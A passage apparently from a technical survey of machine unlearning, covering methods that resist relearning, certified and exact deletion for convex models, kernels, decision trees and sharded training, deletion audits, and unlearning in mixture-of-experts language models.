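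for values of $t$ between 0 and 1, and to check the accuracy of each mixture. Between the original model and the retrained reference, accuracy collapsed partway along. Between the original model and the one that SCRUB produced, it did not, which suggests that SCRUB had left the model in much the same region. Distance turned out to be the more reliable predictor of resistance to relearning.

They then designed methods to increase that distance. *Weight-distance regularisation* minimises

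$$\ell_{\text{retain}}(\theta)-\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2,$$

so the model has to stay accurate on the retain set while its weights move away from the original ones. A simpler method, weight distortion, adds a little random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set. Neither method trains on the forget set at all. They rely on the model losing what the retain set does not keep in place. A third method trains the model so that the halfway mixture performs badly. It did create a barrier between the two models, but it moved the weights less and resisted relearning less.

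Weight-distance regularisation and weight distortion were much more resistant to further training than the earlier methods. This was also true for a larger network and for two other image datasets. Weight-distance regularisation also helped when applied after SCRUB or circuit breakers. TAR, which is meant for this second stage, added no resistance, but its designers developed it for language models.

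The methods that resisted relearning best also had the lowest accuracy on new images. All methods ran for 100 passes through the data, a third as many as the original training. Siddiqui and colleagues report that theirs already resisted relearning better than the others after a single pass, but even one pass through a large language model's training data takes a huge amount of computation.

The distance the weights move can't fully explain robustness. In most networks, two units in the same layer can swap places, along with their connections, without affecting any output, so enough swaps would move the weights a long way without removing anything. Distance seems to predict robustness among these methods because each one disrupts the network, which moves the weights, and then repairs only what is needed for the retain set.

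*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) takes the disruption further by repeatedly mixing the current weights with random ones until they resemble those of an untrained network. If each mixture were 90% current weights and 10% random ones, the original weights would make up about 12% of the mixture after 20 rounds, ignoring any training in between.

### Confining the change to what is particular to the target

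Sondej and colleagues argue that most deletion methods are easy to reverse because they alter the same parts of a model's representations that fine-tuning alters. They focus on the direction of the change to the model rather than its size, and mostly avoid directions that ordinary text also activates strongly.

RepSelect starts from the gradient on the forget set, which shows how each weight would have to change to make the forget set less probable. For one weight matrix, this gradient is itself a matrix $G$, and a standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits it into a sum of simple patterns:

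$$G=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in the layer's input, $u_i$ is a direction in its output, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the pattern. To see what such patterns represent, Sondej and colleagues analysed the layer's activations on text about biological hazards. The strongest directions corresponded to common words and broad terms such as "virus" and "RNA", while the weak ones corresponded to details that seldom occur elsewhere.

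The method then weakens the 512 strongest patterns. It multiplies each by $\sigma_{\min}/\sigma_i$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest strength among the 512, and it does this once for the input side and once for the output side. A pattern of strength $\sigma_i$ therefore ends up with strength

$$\sigma_i\left(\frac{\sigma_{\min}}{\sigma_i}\right)^2=\frac{\sigma_{\min}^2}{\sigma_i}.$$

Patterns of strength 100, 10 and 1 become 0.01, 0.1 and 1, which reverses their order. The weaker patterns outside the 512 stay the same. The method then changes the weights once, using the filtered gradient. Before computing the gradient, Sondej and colleagues train a small add-on that brings out the unwanted behaviour, because a tendency the model already suppresses would otherwise barely show up in the gradient. They discard the add-on afterwards.

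To test their explanation, they compared where fine-tuning and deletion methods change Llama 3.1 8B. Within the directions they examined, 34% of the change from fine-tuning fell in the 50 strongest. The share was 33% to 41% for older deletion methods and about 6% for RepSelect.

Their description of the strong directions as not specific to the forget set is harder to accept. By their own figures, the ten strongest account for 4.3 times as large a share of the variation in forget-set activations as in retain-set activations, compared with only 1.4 times for the weakest hundred they examined. In relative terms, then, the strong directions are more specific to the forget set than the weak ones. Changing them does more damage because they are so active on ordinary text. The filtering does matter in practice, because without it the method failed to delete anything within the permitted damage.

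The main experiment covered five deletion targets: biological hazards, cyberattacks, facts about real people, replies that condone cruelty to animals, and flattery of the user. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model with 15.7 billion parameters. Sondej and colleagues stopped deletion once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had shifted by a small fixed amount, so that all methods did similar damage. They then trained each model for ten passes on material like the forget set, tested it on separate examples, and recorded the highest recovery.

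After RepSelect, Llama's probability for correct answers on biological hazards rose from 2.0% to 3.8% during this training. The original model reached 16.8% and the NPO model 14.8%, so the lasting drop was 13 points for RepSelect and 2 for NPO. In all 15 combinations of model and target, RepSelect's lasting drop was 4 to 40 times that of the best older method. Llama's MMLU score went from 64.0% to 63.8%. Training on harmless biology text brought back only 0.1 points, and a tester who used knowledge of RepSelect to design the training recovered less than with ordinary fine-tuning. A RepSelect run takes 5 to 20 minutes.

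The gains are smaller by other measures. When Llama answered the hazard questions in its own words after relearning, its answers contained 16.9% of the words in the reference answers, against 28.3% for the original model and 25.2% for the best older method. Tendencies also returned more readily than knowledge. For replies condoning cruelty to animals, Llama's probability per token rose from 12.8% after deletion to 17.8% after further training. Sondej and colleagues put the lasting reduction for this target at 13% per token and add that it compounds, so a 50-token reply keeps about 0.1% of its original probability ($0.87^{50}$). But this figure applies to one exact reply, and the squeezing effect can make paraphrases of that reply more likely.

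Without a retrained reference, it is also unclear how much of the rise from 2.0% to 3.8% was recovery and how much was new learning. These are also the developers' own tests, and earlier defences have not held up well when others examined them. Deeb and Roger tried their test on a model protected by RepNoise, a method that scrambles harmful representations to obstruct fine-tuning. After a wide search of training settings, they reached the same accuracy as they did by training the original model.

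### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model with perfectly unlearned behaviour would be robust. They trained a language model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean, with Korean as the ability to delete, and trained a reference model from scratch on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's output probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable.

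Matching the reference model's outputs is the best result an output-based method can achieve, yet when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the copy learned it much faster than the reference. They also trained a model with random starting weights to copy the same outputs, and it learned Korean at about the reference's pace. An experiment with a 300-million-parameter model, which had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, showed the same pattern. The copies behaved the same in each case, so the difference in learning speed must come from what the old weights still contained.

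*Distillation* trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues turned it into a deletion method. They first suppress the ability with an ordinary method such as gradient difference, RMU or maximum entropy (which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens on the forget set). Then they distil the suppressed model into one with random weights. The new model learns only from the old one's outputs, so an ability that never appears in them does not carry over. In some cases the new models relearned the ability almost as slowly as the reference.

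However, distillation does transfer whatever capability the suppressed model still shows. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and reduced accuracy on addition and subtraction to 62%, while maximum entropy left 1.3% and 80%. Distillation after RMU was correspondingly less robust than distillation after maximum entropy, though still much more robust than RMU alone.

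Distilling into a fresh model takes about as many training steps as building the model did. To save computation, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which resets the suppressed model only partly. The new model starts from

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha=0.6$, each weight keeps 40% of its old value. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger $\alpha$ gave more robust deletion and needed more repair, while the amount of noise mattered much less. Even shrinking the weights without adding any noise could work.

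At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as robust as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. It may save even more on labelling, because filtering requires labels for the entire training set and UNDO needed them for only 0.01% of it. Methods that only suppress the ability lost most of their effect in the same relearning tests, as did RepNoise and *sharpness-aware minimisation*, which searches for weights where small changes make little difference to the outputs.

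The results were weaker when Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to an existing model, Google's Gemma-2-2B (about two billion parameters), to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests. UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration but lowered the MMLU score by 4.9 percentage points on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. They had to use $\alpha=0.25$ because the model did not recover from stronger resets. At $\alpha=0.6$, its MMLU score after repair was 25%, no better than guessing, compared with 55% originally.

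They attribute this to too little repair. They distilled for about seven hours on one processor, using 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion in Gemma's original training. In the small experiments, repair at $\alpha=0.6$ had taken about 35% of the original data for the language task and 20% for arithmetic. If the lower share applied to Gemma, repair would need 400 billion tokens, over a thousand times what they used. A developer that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one would do most of that training anyway, and could add the suppression step beforehand with little extra computation.

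## Exact and certified deletion of training examples

A relearning test can show that a deletion failed, but it can't prove that one worked. Some kinds of model allow such a proof because their structure lets an operator calculate what retraining would have produced, or limit how far the model left after deletion can be from it. Nearly all the methods that provide this proof are for untraining, and most need the retain set, or some record of it, as well as the forget set.

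### Models built from totals

Cohen, Kohen and colleagues give the example of a published sum in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*. A sum, like an average, allows deletion by subtraction. Cao and Yang applied the same method to any model that depends on the data only through a fixed list of totals. For example, a naive Bayes spam filter needs only counts of how many spam and ordinary messages contain each word. If "invoice" appears in 30 of 100 spam messages and the operator deletes one of the 30, the estimated frequency falls from 30% to 29/99, or about 29.3%, which is the same figure retraining would give.

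Cao and Yang's method requires the list of totals to be fixed before training starts. But a neural network needs a new total at every step, the gradient at its current weights, and those weights depend on all the earlier totals. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) note in *Machine Unlearning* that the method's result can then drift without limit from the retrained result unless training takes only a few steps.

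### Linear and convex models

Logistic regression and similar linear models don't reduce to a fixed list of totals, but they have a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl. With a penalty on large weights, the bowl has a single lowest point, and deleting an example moves that point slightly. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, estimate where it moves. Their models minimise

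$$L(w;D)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w^{\top}x_i,y_i)+\frac{\lambda n}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. Let $w^*$ be the original weights and $\Delta$ the gradient at $w^*$ of the deleted example's loss, including its share of the penalty. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the loss on the remaining examples. The new weights are

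$$w^-=w^*+H^{-1}\Delta.$$

This is one step of Newton's method, which fits a parabola to the loss and moves to the parabola's lowest point. Suppose a model has one weight and no penalty, and fits the numbers 2, 4 and 9 by least squares. The best weight is their mean, 5. To delete the 9, the operator computes its gradient, $2(5-9)=-8$, and the second derivative for the other two numbers, $2+2=4$. The step is $-8/4=-2$, so the new weight is 3, the mean of 2 and 4. The result is exact because the squared loss is a parabola.

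The logistic regression loss is only approximately a parabola near $w^*$, so the step slightly misses the new lowest point. Guo and colleagues measure the miss by the gradient where the step lands, which would be zero at the lowest point. For inputs of length at most 1, this gradient has length at most $1/(\lambda^2(n-1))$. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $n=10{,}001$ examples, the bound is 0.01.

A small residual can still give the deleted person away. If only one training example affects a certain weight, retraining without it leaves the weight at zero. A value of 0.0001 would then reveal that the example was once in the data. Guo and colleagues hide the residual by adding a random term $b^{\top}w$ to the loss during the original training, before any request arrives. If each entry of $b$ comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, deletion satisfies the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$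 inequalities as long as

$$\text{total residual}\le\frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{c},\qquad \delta=1.5\,e^{-c^2/2}.$$

For $\delta=0.0001$, $c$ is about 4.4, so at $\varepsilon=1$ the noise must be at least 4.4 times the total residual. Guo and colleagues call this guarantee *certified removal*. Each deletion adds to the total residual, and when the next deletion would push it past the limit, the operator has to retrain with fresh noise.

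More noise allows more deletions but makes the model less accurate. In a test on photographs of scenes, Guo and colleagues accepted a fall in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3% so that the model could handle over 10,000 deletions before retraining. A deletion took 0.48 seconds, while retraining took 124 seconds. The model was a linear classifier that used features from a network trained on public images, and the certificate covers only the classifier. In a separate test on handwritten digits, oddly shaped 3s and 8s moved the weights most and so used up most of the budget.

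One Newton step may not be enough for a model with many weights relative to its data. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that the noise needed after $t$ steps, when deleting $m$ of $n$ examples, scales as $(m^3/n)^{2^{t-2}}$. For one deletion among 10,000 examples, this gives 0.01 after one step and 0.0001 after two, ignoring constants. With one step, the noise is large enough to damage what the model should keep, and the extra computation for a second step is small by comparison.

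### Kernel methods

A kernel method predicts by comparing a new input with stored training examples:

$$f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i).$$

Here $k$ measures similarity and $\alpha_i$ is the coefficient of example $i$. Removing one example's term from the sum does not fully delete the example, because the other coefficients were fitted with that example in the training set. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) lists kernel methods among the model families that have their own deletion algorithms.

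Kernel ridge regression, which uses squared error and a penalty, has an exact correction. Let $K$ be the table of similarities between training examples, $I$ the identity matrix and $M=K+\lambda I$. The coefficients are $\alpha=M^{-1}y$, and after deleting example $n$ they become

$$\alpha_i'=\alpha_i-\frac{(M^{-1})_{in}}{(M^{-1})_{nn}}\,\alpha_n.$$

Suppose two examples have labels 1 and −1, a similarity of 0.5 to each other and 1 to themselves, and $\lambda=1$. Their coefficients are 0.667 and −0.667. Deleting the second example changes the first coefficient to 0.5, the value obtained by fitting the first example alone. If the operator only dropped the second term, the first coefficient would stay at 0.667 and still reflect the deleted example.

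For $n$ training examples, the correction takes time proportional to $n^2$, while refitting takes time proportional to $n^3$. But the table has $n^2$ entries, or a trillion for a million examples, so this kind of exact deletion suits small datasets.

In a support vector machine, most examples usually have a coefficient of zero, and deleting one of those leaves the classifier unchanged. Deleting any other example requires the retain set, so the impossibility result of Radić and colleagues doesn't apply here, because it covers methods that use only the model and the forget set.

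### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of questions, such as whether a patient is over 40. Training picks each question by how well it separates the labels, so deleting one example may change the best question at some node and everything below it. *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) describes a random forest (a collection of trees whose predictions are averaged) that rebuilds only the parts that have to change when an example is deleted.

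Each node stores counts of the examples and labels on either side of every candidate question. To delete an example, the procedure follows its path from the root, lowering the counts and rescoring the questions at each node. If the current question is still the best, it moves down to the next node. Otherwise, it rebuilds the whole subtree from the remaining examples, which the leaves store. Nodes off the path need no change.

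Suppose a node in a decision tree has ten patients. Five under 40 are healthy, a 43-year-old is ill, a 47-year-old is healthy, and three over 50 are ill. Training can score each split with the Gini index, the chance that two random draws from the same branch have different labels, averaged over the branches by size. Splitting at 40 scores 0.16 and splitting at 50 scores 0.17, so training chooses 40 for its lower score. If the 43-year-old withdraws, splitting at 50 separates the healthy patients from the ill ones and scores 0, so the deletion procedure has to rebuild this subtree.

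Rebuilding takes longest near the root, where a node has the most examples. Brophy and Lowd therefore choose the questions in the top layers at random, and these need replacing only if one of their branches becomes empty. Lower down, they consider only a small random sample of thresholds at each node, and 5 to 25 per attribute is enough for accurate predictions.

Brophy and Lowd prove that deletion from their random forests is exact. Across 14 datasets, deletion was typically 100 to 10,000 times faster than retraining, with less than a 1% loss in predictive performance. In the worst case, the best split changes at the root of every tree, and deletion takes as long as retraining. The forest also needs extra memory to store the counts and each tree's lists of training examples.

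### Separate models for separate shards

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), a method developed by Bourtoule and colleagues, makes deletion exact for any kind of model, including a neural network. It divides the data into separate shards, trains one model independently on each, and combines their predictions by vote. To delete an example, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

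With 20 equal shards, one deletion means retraining on 5% of the data. The saving shrinks when many requests arrive together, because they fall in different shards. For $K$ random deletions and $S$ shards, the expected share of the data to retrain on is about

$$1-\left(1-\frac1S\right)^K.$$

A batch of 20 deletions across 20 shards affects about 12.8 shards, or 64% of the data, and a batch of 60 affects 95%. Bourtoule and colleagues put the limit for a useful saving at about three requests per shard. Handling 20 requests one at a time instead takes about one full training run in total, compared with 20 for an ordinary model.

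Slicing shortens retraining a little further. The operator adds each shard's data in stages and saves the model before each stage, so retraining can start from the last version saved before the deleted example was added. For a single random deletion, this makes retraining at most 1.5 times faster on average, and it requires storing all the saved versions.

Sharding lowers accuracy because each model learns from less data. In tests by Bourtoule and colleagues with 20 shards and 50 slices, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on two simple tasks. Deletion was 4.63 times faster than retraining for 8 requests on shopping records and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. On ImageNet, the same setup reduced top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) by 19.45 points, and deletion was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests.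 ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million images, so each shard had only about 64 images per class.

Starting every model from a network trained on public data reduces the accuracy lost to sharding. When Bourtoule and colleagues started from an ImageNet network and trained on CIFAR-100 with ten shards, top-5 accuracy fell by less than one percentage point and top-1 accuracy by about four. The deletion guarantee then covers only the later training, so it does not help someone whose photograph was in the public data.

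An operator who knows which people are likely to ask for deletion can put their data in a few small shards, so that most requests affect the same few models. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that this could harm fairness, for instance if people from a group the model treats badly are more likely to ask for deletion.

The exactness proof also assumes that people don't choose their deletion requests in response to the models they see. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that if they do, the pattern of later requests may carry information about an example that has already been deleted. The paper proposes choosing the shards independently of one another, so that they may overlap, and proves a deletion guarantee for this version that holds even when requests depend on the models.

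### Stores that an operator can edit

An operator can simply delete an entry from an external store, such as a nearest-neighbour list or a retrieval database. In a retrieval database, the operator also has to delete copies of the document, its numerical index entry and any stored summaries.

Subtraction can also delete items from a memory that mixes its contents together. In *Kathleen Remembers*, Fountzoulas (2026) added such a memory, a single list of 2,048 numbers, to a small language model that reads text byte by byte. To store an item, the model combines a vector for the preceding text with a vector for the next byte and adds the result to the list. When similar text appears again, the reverse operation approximately recovers the byte. The vectors for each byte are random and fixed, so an operator who still has the text of a fact can recompute what the model added and subtract it.

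In a test on passages that each contained five invented facts, subtracting one fact cut the model's accuracy on that fact from 82.5% to 4.3%, close to the chance level of 3.8%. Accuracy on the other four facts was 84.1%. Results were similar for passages four times as long as those in training.

This was a small synthetic test of a model with about 0.2 million parameters, reported in a single-author preprint. The memory also holds what the model has read in its current input, and subtraction does not change the trained weights. Fountzoulas compares the method to the legal right to erasure, but the method would satisfy an erasure request only if the personal data were stored only in the memory. When Fountzoulas attached the memory to a model that works with whole words, the memory added little.

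### Why deep networks are harder

A Newton step works because a convex loss has a single lowest point, which stays near the old one when an example is removed. The loss of a deep network has many low points, and training without an example may lead to a different one. According to Bourtoule and colleagues, no efficient formula measures how one example changed a network's weights. Size is another obstacle, because the method of Guo and colleagues has to invert the Hessian, which would have $10^{18}$ entries for a network with a billion weights.

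A few methods offer certificates for non-convex losses. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) tested two of them. Model clipping limits the size of the weights and adds noise while fine-tuning on the retain set. Rewind-to-delete continues training from an earlier saved version of the model, without the deleted examples. The proof for rewind-to-delete covers only training that uses the whole dataset at every step, but large networks train on small batches.

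The audit checks whether someone can tell which examples a method has deleted. The auditor sets aside several batches of data. In each run, the auditor adds a random half of them to the training set, trains a model, uses the method to delete that half, and guesses from the resulting model which batches were deleted. With ten batches there are 252 possible halves, so a blind guess is right 0.40% of the time. If the method satisfies the inequalities with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, guesses can be right at most about 0.48% of the time. If they are reliably better than that, the true $\varepsilon$ must be larger.

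On CIFAR-100 and Shakespeare text, the audit gave very small lower bounds on $\varepsilon$ for the two certified methods. For methods without certificates, including gradient ascent and fine-tuning on the retain set, the bounds often exceeded 50 to 60. At $\varepsilon=50$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about $5\times10^{21}$, too large to provide a meaningful guarantee. A small lower bound means only that this audit found no violation, so the assurance for the certified methods still comes from the proof. The auditor knew the starting weights and the order of the data, which an outside attacker usually would not.

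Hsu and colleagues look for a subtler trace, which they call *residual knowledge*. They slightly alter a forgotten photograph and check whether the model still recognises it when a retrained model does not. On CIFAR-10, small alterations revealed residual knowledge for over 7% of the forget set. They argue that certificates don't naturally extend to altered inputs. A certificate does limit how often deletion produces a model that recognises any particular altered photograph, but an attacker can choose the alteration after seeing the model. By their formula, the probability that this choice weakens the guarantee is about 0.03% when $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.0001$. Residual knowledge is therefore a greater concern for deep networks without certificates.

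### Predicting what retraining would give

Data attribution offers another approach for deep networks. It estimates how much each training example contributes to each of the model's outputs, usually by training many models on random subsets of the data and fitting a linear formula to the results. Adding up the contributions of the forget set then gives a prediction of the retrained model's output on an input $x$:

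$$\hat f_{D\setminus S}(x)=f_D(x)-\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i(x),$$

where $f_D(x)$ is the original model's output and $\beta_i(x)$ is the estimated contribution of example $i$. If the original model gives a photograph a score of 4.0 for "cat", and two forgotten images contributed 1.2 and 0.5, the predicted score is 2.3. In *datamodel matching*, which Georgiev and co-authors proposed in 2024, the operator makes such predictions for many inputs and fine-tunes the original model until its outputs match them. This gives the deletion method a specific target without a retrained model for each request.

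The match is only as good as the predictions, and it comes with no proof. A linear formula can also be wrong when examples overlap. If either of two near-identical photographs is enough to teach the model a label, deleting one should change nothing. But a formula fitted to models trained on random halves of the data would assign each photograph half the effect and predict that deleting one makes the model worse. The many training runs also require a lot of computation up front, though the operator can reuse the estimates for later requests.

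### Influence left in the optimiser

A company that keeps training its model also saves the *optimiser state*, the record that the training procedure uses to compute its next step. Correcting the weights after a deletion doesn't correct this record. In *Form and Function*, Stewart (2026) studied this problem in online L-BFGS, a procedure that estimates the curvature of the loss from its recent steps. The deleted data affects the stored steps, which affect every later update.

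Stewart compared several repairs with a simulated training run that never included the deleted data. Correcting only the weights failed, and so did removing only the stored steps that came directly from the deleted data. For randomly chosen deletions, correcting only the weights even moved the combined state further from where it should have been. Replaying recent training without the deleted data worked if the replay went back far enough. A replay as long as the optimiser's memory was enough for recent examples, but older ones needed a replay five times as long to bring the error close to zero, because the data had by then influenced later steps that the optimiser still stored.

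These are simulations with convex losses in a single-author preprint, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect is in a deep network. But the common optimisers for deep networks also keep running averages of past gradients. Neel and colleagues distinguish a guarantee for the published model from one for everything the operator keeps, and this problem is a practical case of that difference. The problem matters only if the operator resumes training from the saved state or someone else obtains that state.

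### Deletions that expose other people

Even perfect retraining can harm privacy. If a company publishes a sum before and after Alice withdraws, anyone can subtract to learn her number. Cohen and colleagues are more concerned about people who never asked for deletion. If the values are 1, 3, 5, 8 and 9, the median is 5. When Alice withdraws her 9, the median of the remaining four (taking the lower of the two middle values) becomes 3, which reveals someone else's value.

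An exact median reveals one person's value even without deletions, so Cohen and colleagues also construct a task that is safe until deletion begins. The system publishes noisy statistics about a dataset, and the number of marker records in the data determines which ones. A single release can protect everyone's privacy. But an attacker who planted the markers can withdraw them gradually, and each retraining produces different statistics about everyone else. Together, these statistics reveal almost the whole dataset, although the attacker needs only a few records. The task is artificial, but it proves that no algorithm can perform it, match perfect retraining and also protect the people who remain.

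Cohen and colleagues instead propose requiring that updates reveal nothing about the remaining people beyond what follows from the first release and the deleted values. A noisy sum can meet this requirement. Suppose the true sum is 500 and a company adds noise of 3 and publishes 503. When someone withdraws a 7, the company keeps the same noise and publishes 496. The update still reveals the 7, but Cohen and colleagues think people may accept that risk when they withdraw their own data. Other models built from a short list of totals can work the same way, so Cao and Yang's approach meets the requirement if the operator adds noise to the totals at the start.

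### Auditing the procedure

Someone who requests deletion may also want evidence that it happened. Like Liu, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the weights can't provide this evidence, because different datasets can yield the same weights.

Even a complete training log may not prove that a company deleted an example. Each training step uses the average gradient over a small batch, and different batches can have almost the same average. For example, a batch with gradients 2 and 4 and a batch with gradients 1 and 5 both average 3, so they move the weights equally. A dishonest company could replace every logged batch that contained the withdrawn example with another batch that has nearly the same average. The log would then describe a plausible training run without that example, even though the company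 had not changed the model. Thudi and colleagues report that such forgery is possible for standard models and datasets, up to a small error at each step.

"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that only a procedure can count as unlearning, and that a company can prove at most that it ran a suitable one. It suggests verifiable computation, which lets an outsider check that a program ran as claimed. It also claims to invalidate all existing approximate methods, which goes too far. Its argument does rule out any definition based only on whether the final weights are close to those of a retrained model. But the certificates of Guo and colleagues already concern the procedure, since they compare the probabilities of all the models it could produce, and so they can't be checked by looking at one set of weights.

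The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues also tests the procedure, by running it many times on data the auditor chose. It can show that a method doesn't do what its designers claim, but users can't learn from it whether the company applied that method to the model it released. Users could try to check this by planting a backdoor in their own data and testing whether it disappears after deletion. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite work showing that a dishonest provider can fool these checks too.

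## Deletion in mixture-of-experts, reasoning and image models

Exact deletion works where a model's structure helps the operator, but other models have structures that make deletion harder. Researchers developed most deletion methods for language models on *dense* models, which use all their weights for every token and answer straight away. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, a reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and an image generator takes an unfinished picture as input along with the prompt. In all three, a deletion method can reach a low loss while leaving most of the knowledge in place.

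### How a router can hide an expert

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many separate networks, the experts, and a *router* that sends each token through a few of them. The router is a matrix $\Theta$ with one row per expert. For a token with activations $x$, it gives expert $j$ the score $s_j=\Theta_j x$, and the layer runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores. If $E$ is this top-$k$ set and $f_j(x)$ is the output of expert $j$, the layer's output is

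$$y=\sum_{j\in E}\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{i\in E}e^{s_i}}\,f_j(x).$$

Suppose $k=2$ and four experts score 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 and −1.0. The first two run, with weights of 0.62 and 0.38. If the first expert stores the model's information about a virus, a deletion method could try to erase that information from the expert's parameters. It could also lower the expert's score by 0.9, to 1.1, so that the third expert runs instead. The first expert would then still store all the information but no longer run for this token.

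Lowering the score takes much less change. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *GRIP* that a single linear map controls access to every expert in the layer. They also measured larger gradients for the routers than for the experts, so ordinary training changes the routers more readily.

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first reported this shift in *SEUF*. On text about hazardous subjects, 6 to 9 of the 64 experts in each layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite handled most of the tokens. As gradient ascent continued, the model used fewer of its original experts for the forget set, while the forget loss kept improving.

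In one test, researchers trained only the routers of Qwen1.5-MoE, a 14.3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 41.9% to 25.3%, about the level of guessing, although the experts were unchanged. Changing the routing alone can therefore produce a perfect forgetting score. But the model's MMLU score also fell, from 59.8% to 29.8%, so the new routes had cut it off from much of its general knowledge too.

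The shift routes the forget set away from the experts that hold the knowledge, so the method no longer deletes that knowledge from them. The forget set goes instead to experts that never held the knowledge, and changing their weights to remove it damages their other abilities. Zhuang and colleagues attribute most of the fall in general ability to this damage.

Freezing the routers doesn't keep their choices fixed, because those choices depend on the activations that reach the routers, and these change when deletion alters the experts in earlier layers. When Zhuang and colleagues trained only the experts of Qwen1.5-MoE, its MMLU score still fell to 32.4%.

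### One expert, all experts or a chosen few

SEUF confines deletion to one expert. It runs a sample of the forget set through the model, averages the weight that the routers give each expert, and picks the expert with the highest average in the whole model. It then trains only this expert and its router, which make up about 0.06% of the model's parameters. An extra loss term keeps the expert in use. The term is $\lVert g-a\rVert^2$, where $g$ is the list of weights the router assigns and $a$ is a list with 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the others.

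SEUF works alongside an ordinary deletion method. Adding it to RMU on Qwen1.5-MoE raised the MMLU score after deletion from 35.6% to 53.5%, while WMDP accuracy stayed close to guessing. The choice of expert mattered, because a random one left WMDP accuracy at 35.1%. Using more experts lowered the MMLU score. Zhuang and colleagues tested this with gradient ascent on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, comparing models with about 25% accuracy on WMDP. The MMLU score was 51.0% with one expert, 46.5% with six in the same layer and 25.7% with six in different layers.

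These results are hard to reconcile with erasure. If six to nine experts in every layer handle most of the hazardous text, changing one expert in one layer cannot have removed what the others store, because SEUF leaves their weights unchanged. Zhuang and colleagues attacked one of their models with 400 optimised prompts and recovered nothing, but the prompts still had to pass through the altered expert, so the attack's failure does not show that the knowledge was erased.

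Zhu and colleagues raise the same objection to using a single expert. They also object to the extra loss term, because a penalty only discourages the routes from drifting. Their own method, GRIP, leaves all the experts free to change and puts a strict limit on the routers. If a retained input used expert $j$ before deletion, the expert's score on that input must stay the same. Let the columns of $X$ be these inputs, and let $u$ be the change that the deletion method proposes for row $j$ of the router. GRIP replaces it with

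$$\bar u=\left(I-X(X^{\top}X)^{\dagger}X^{\top}\right)u,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse. This keeps only the part of $u$ at right angles to every column of $X$.

For example, suppose a retained input is $(1,0)$, a hazardous input is $(0.6,0.8)$ and the proposed change is $(-0.4,-0.3)$. This change would lower the expert's score by 0.4 on the retained input and by 0.48 on the hazardous one. GRIP reduces the change to $(0,-0.3)$, which doesn't affect the score on the retained input but still lowers the score on the hazardous one by 0.24. The shortcut partly remains because GRIP blocks rerouting of hazardous inputs only to the extent that they resemble retained ones.

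An expert's score may rise or fall on a retained input that did not use it, as long as it doesn't overtake the score of an expert that the input did use. This freedom proved necessary, because WMDP accuracy stayed at 38% when Zhu and colleagues held every score fixed on the retain set. They enforce the limits on one small batch at a time, since checking the whole retain set at every step would take too much computation, and training takes 1.71 times as long as without GRIP. A faster version, which takes 1.21 times as long, lets the routers drift and then corrects each one in a single calculation.

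Zhu and colleagues track the routes with a measure they call routing stability. It divides the number of experts an input uses both before and after deletion by the total number of different experts it uses across the two. An input that used experts 1, 2, 3 and 4 and now uses 1, 2, 5 and 6 scores 2/6, or 0.33. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, gradient difference reduced average stability to 0.21, and adding GRIP raised it to 0.94. With GRIP, stability was also at least 0.94 for every other deletion method they tried. The model also kept more of its other knowledge. When they added GRIP to RMU, accuracy on retained material rose from 35% to 65%, near the 70% that earlier work reported for a dense model.

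But this average covers only inputs from the retain set, so it can't show whether questions from the forget set still reach their old experts. SEUF also scored about 0.9 on it. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran a separate test, *expert forcing*, in which they overrode the routers and sent each forgotten question through the experts the original model would have used. Accuracy rose from 26% to 37% without any protection, from 25% to 33% after SEUF, and from 24% to 27%, barely above guessing, after GRIP. They report these percentage-point gains as "recovery rates" of 11%, 8% and 3%.

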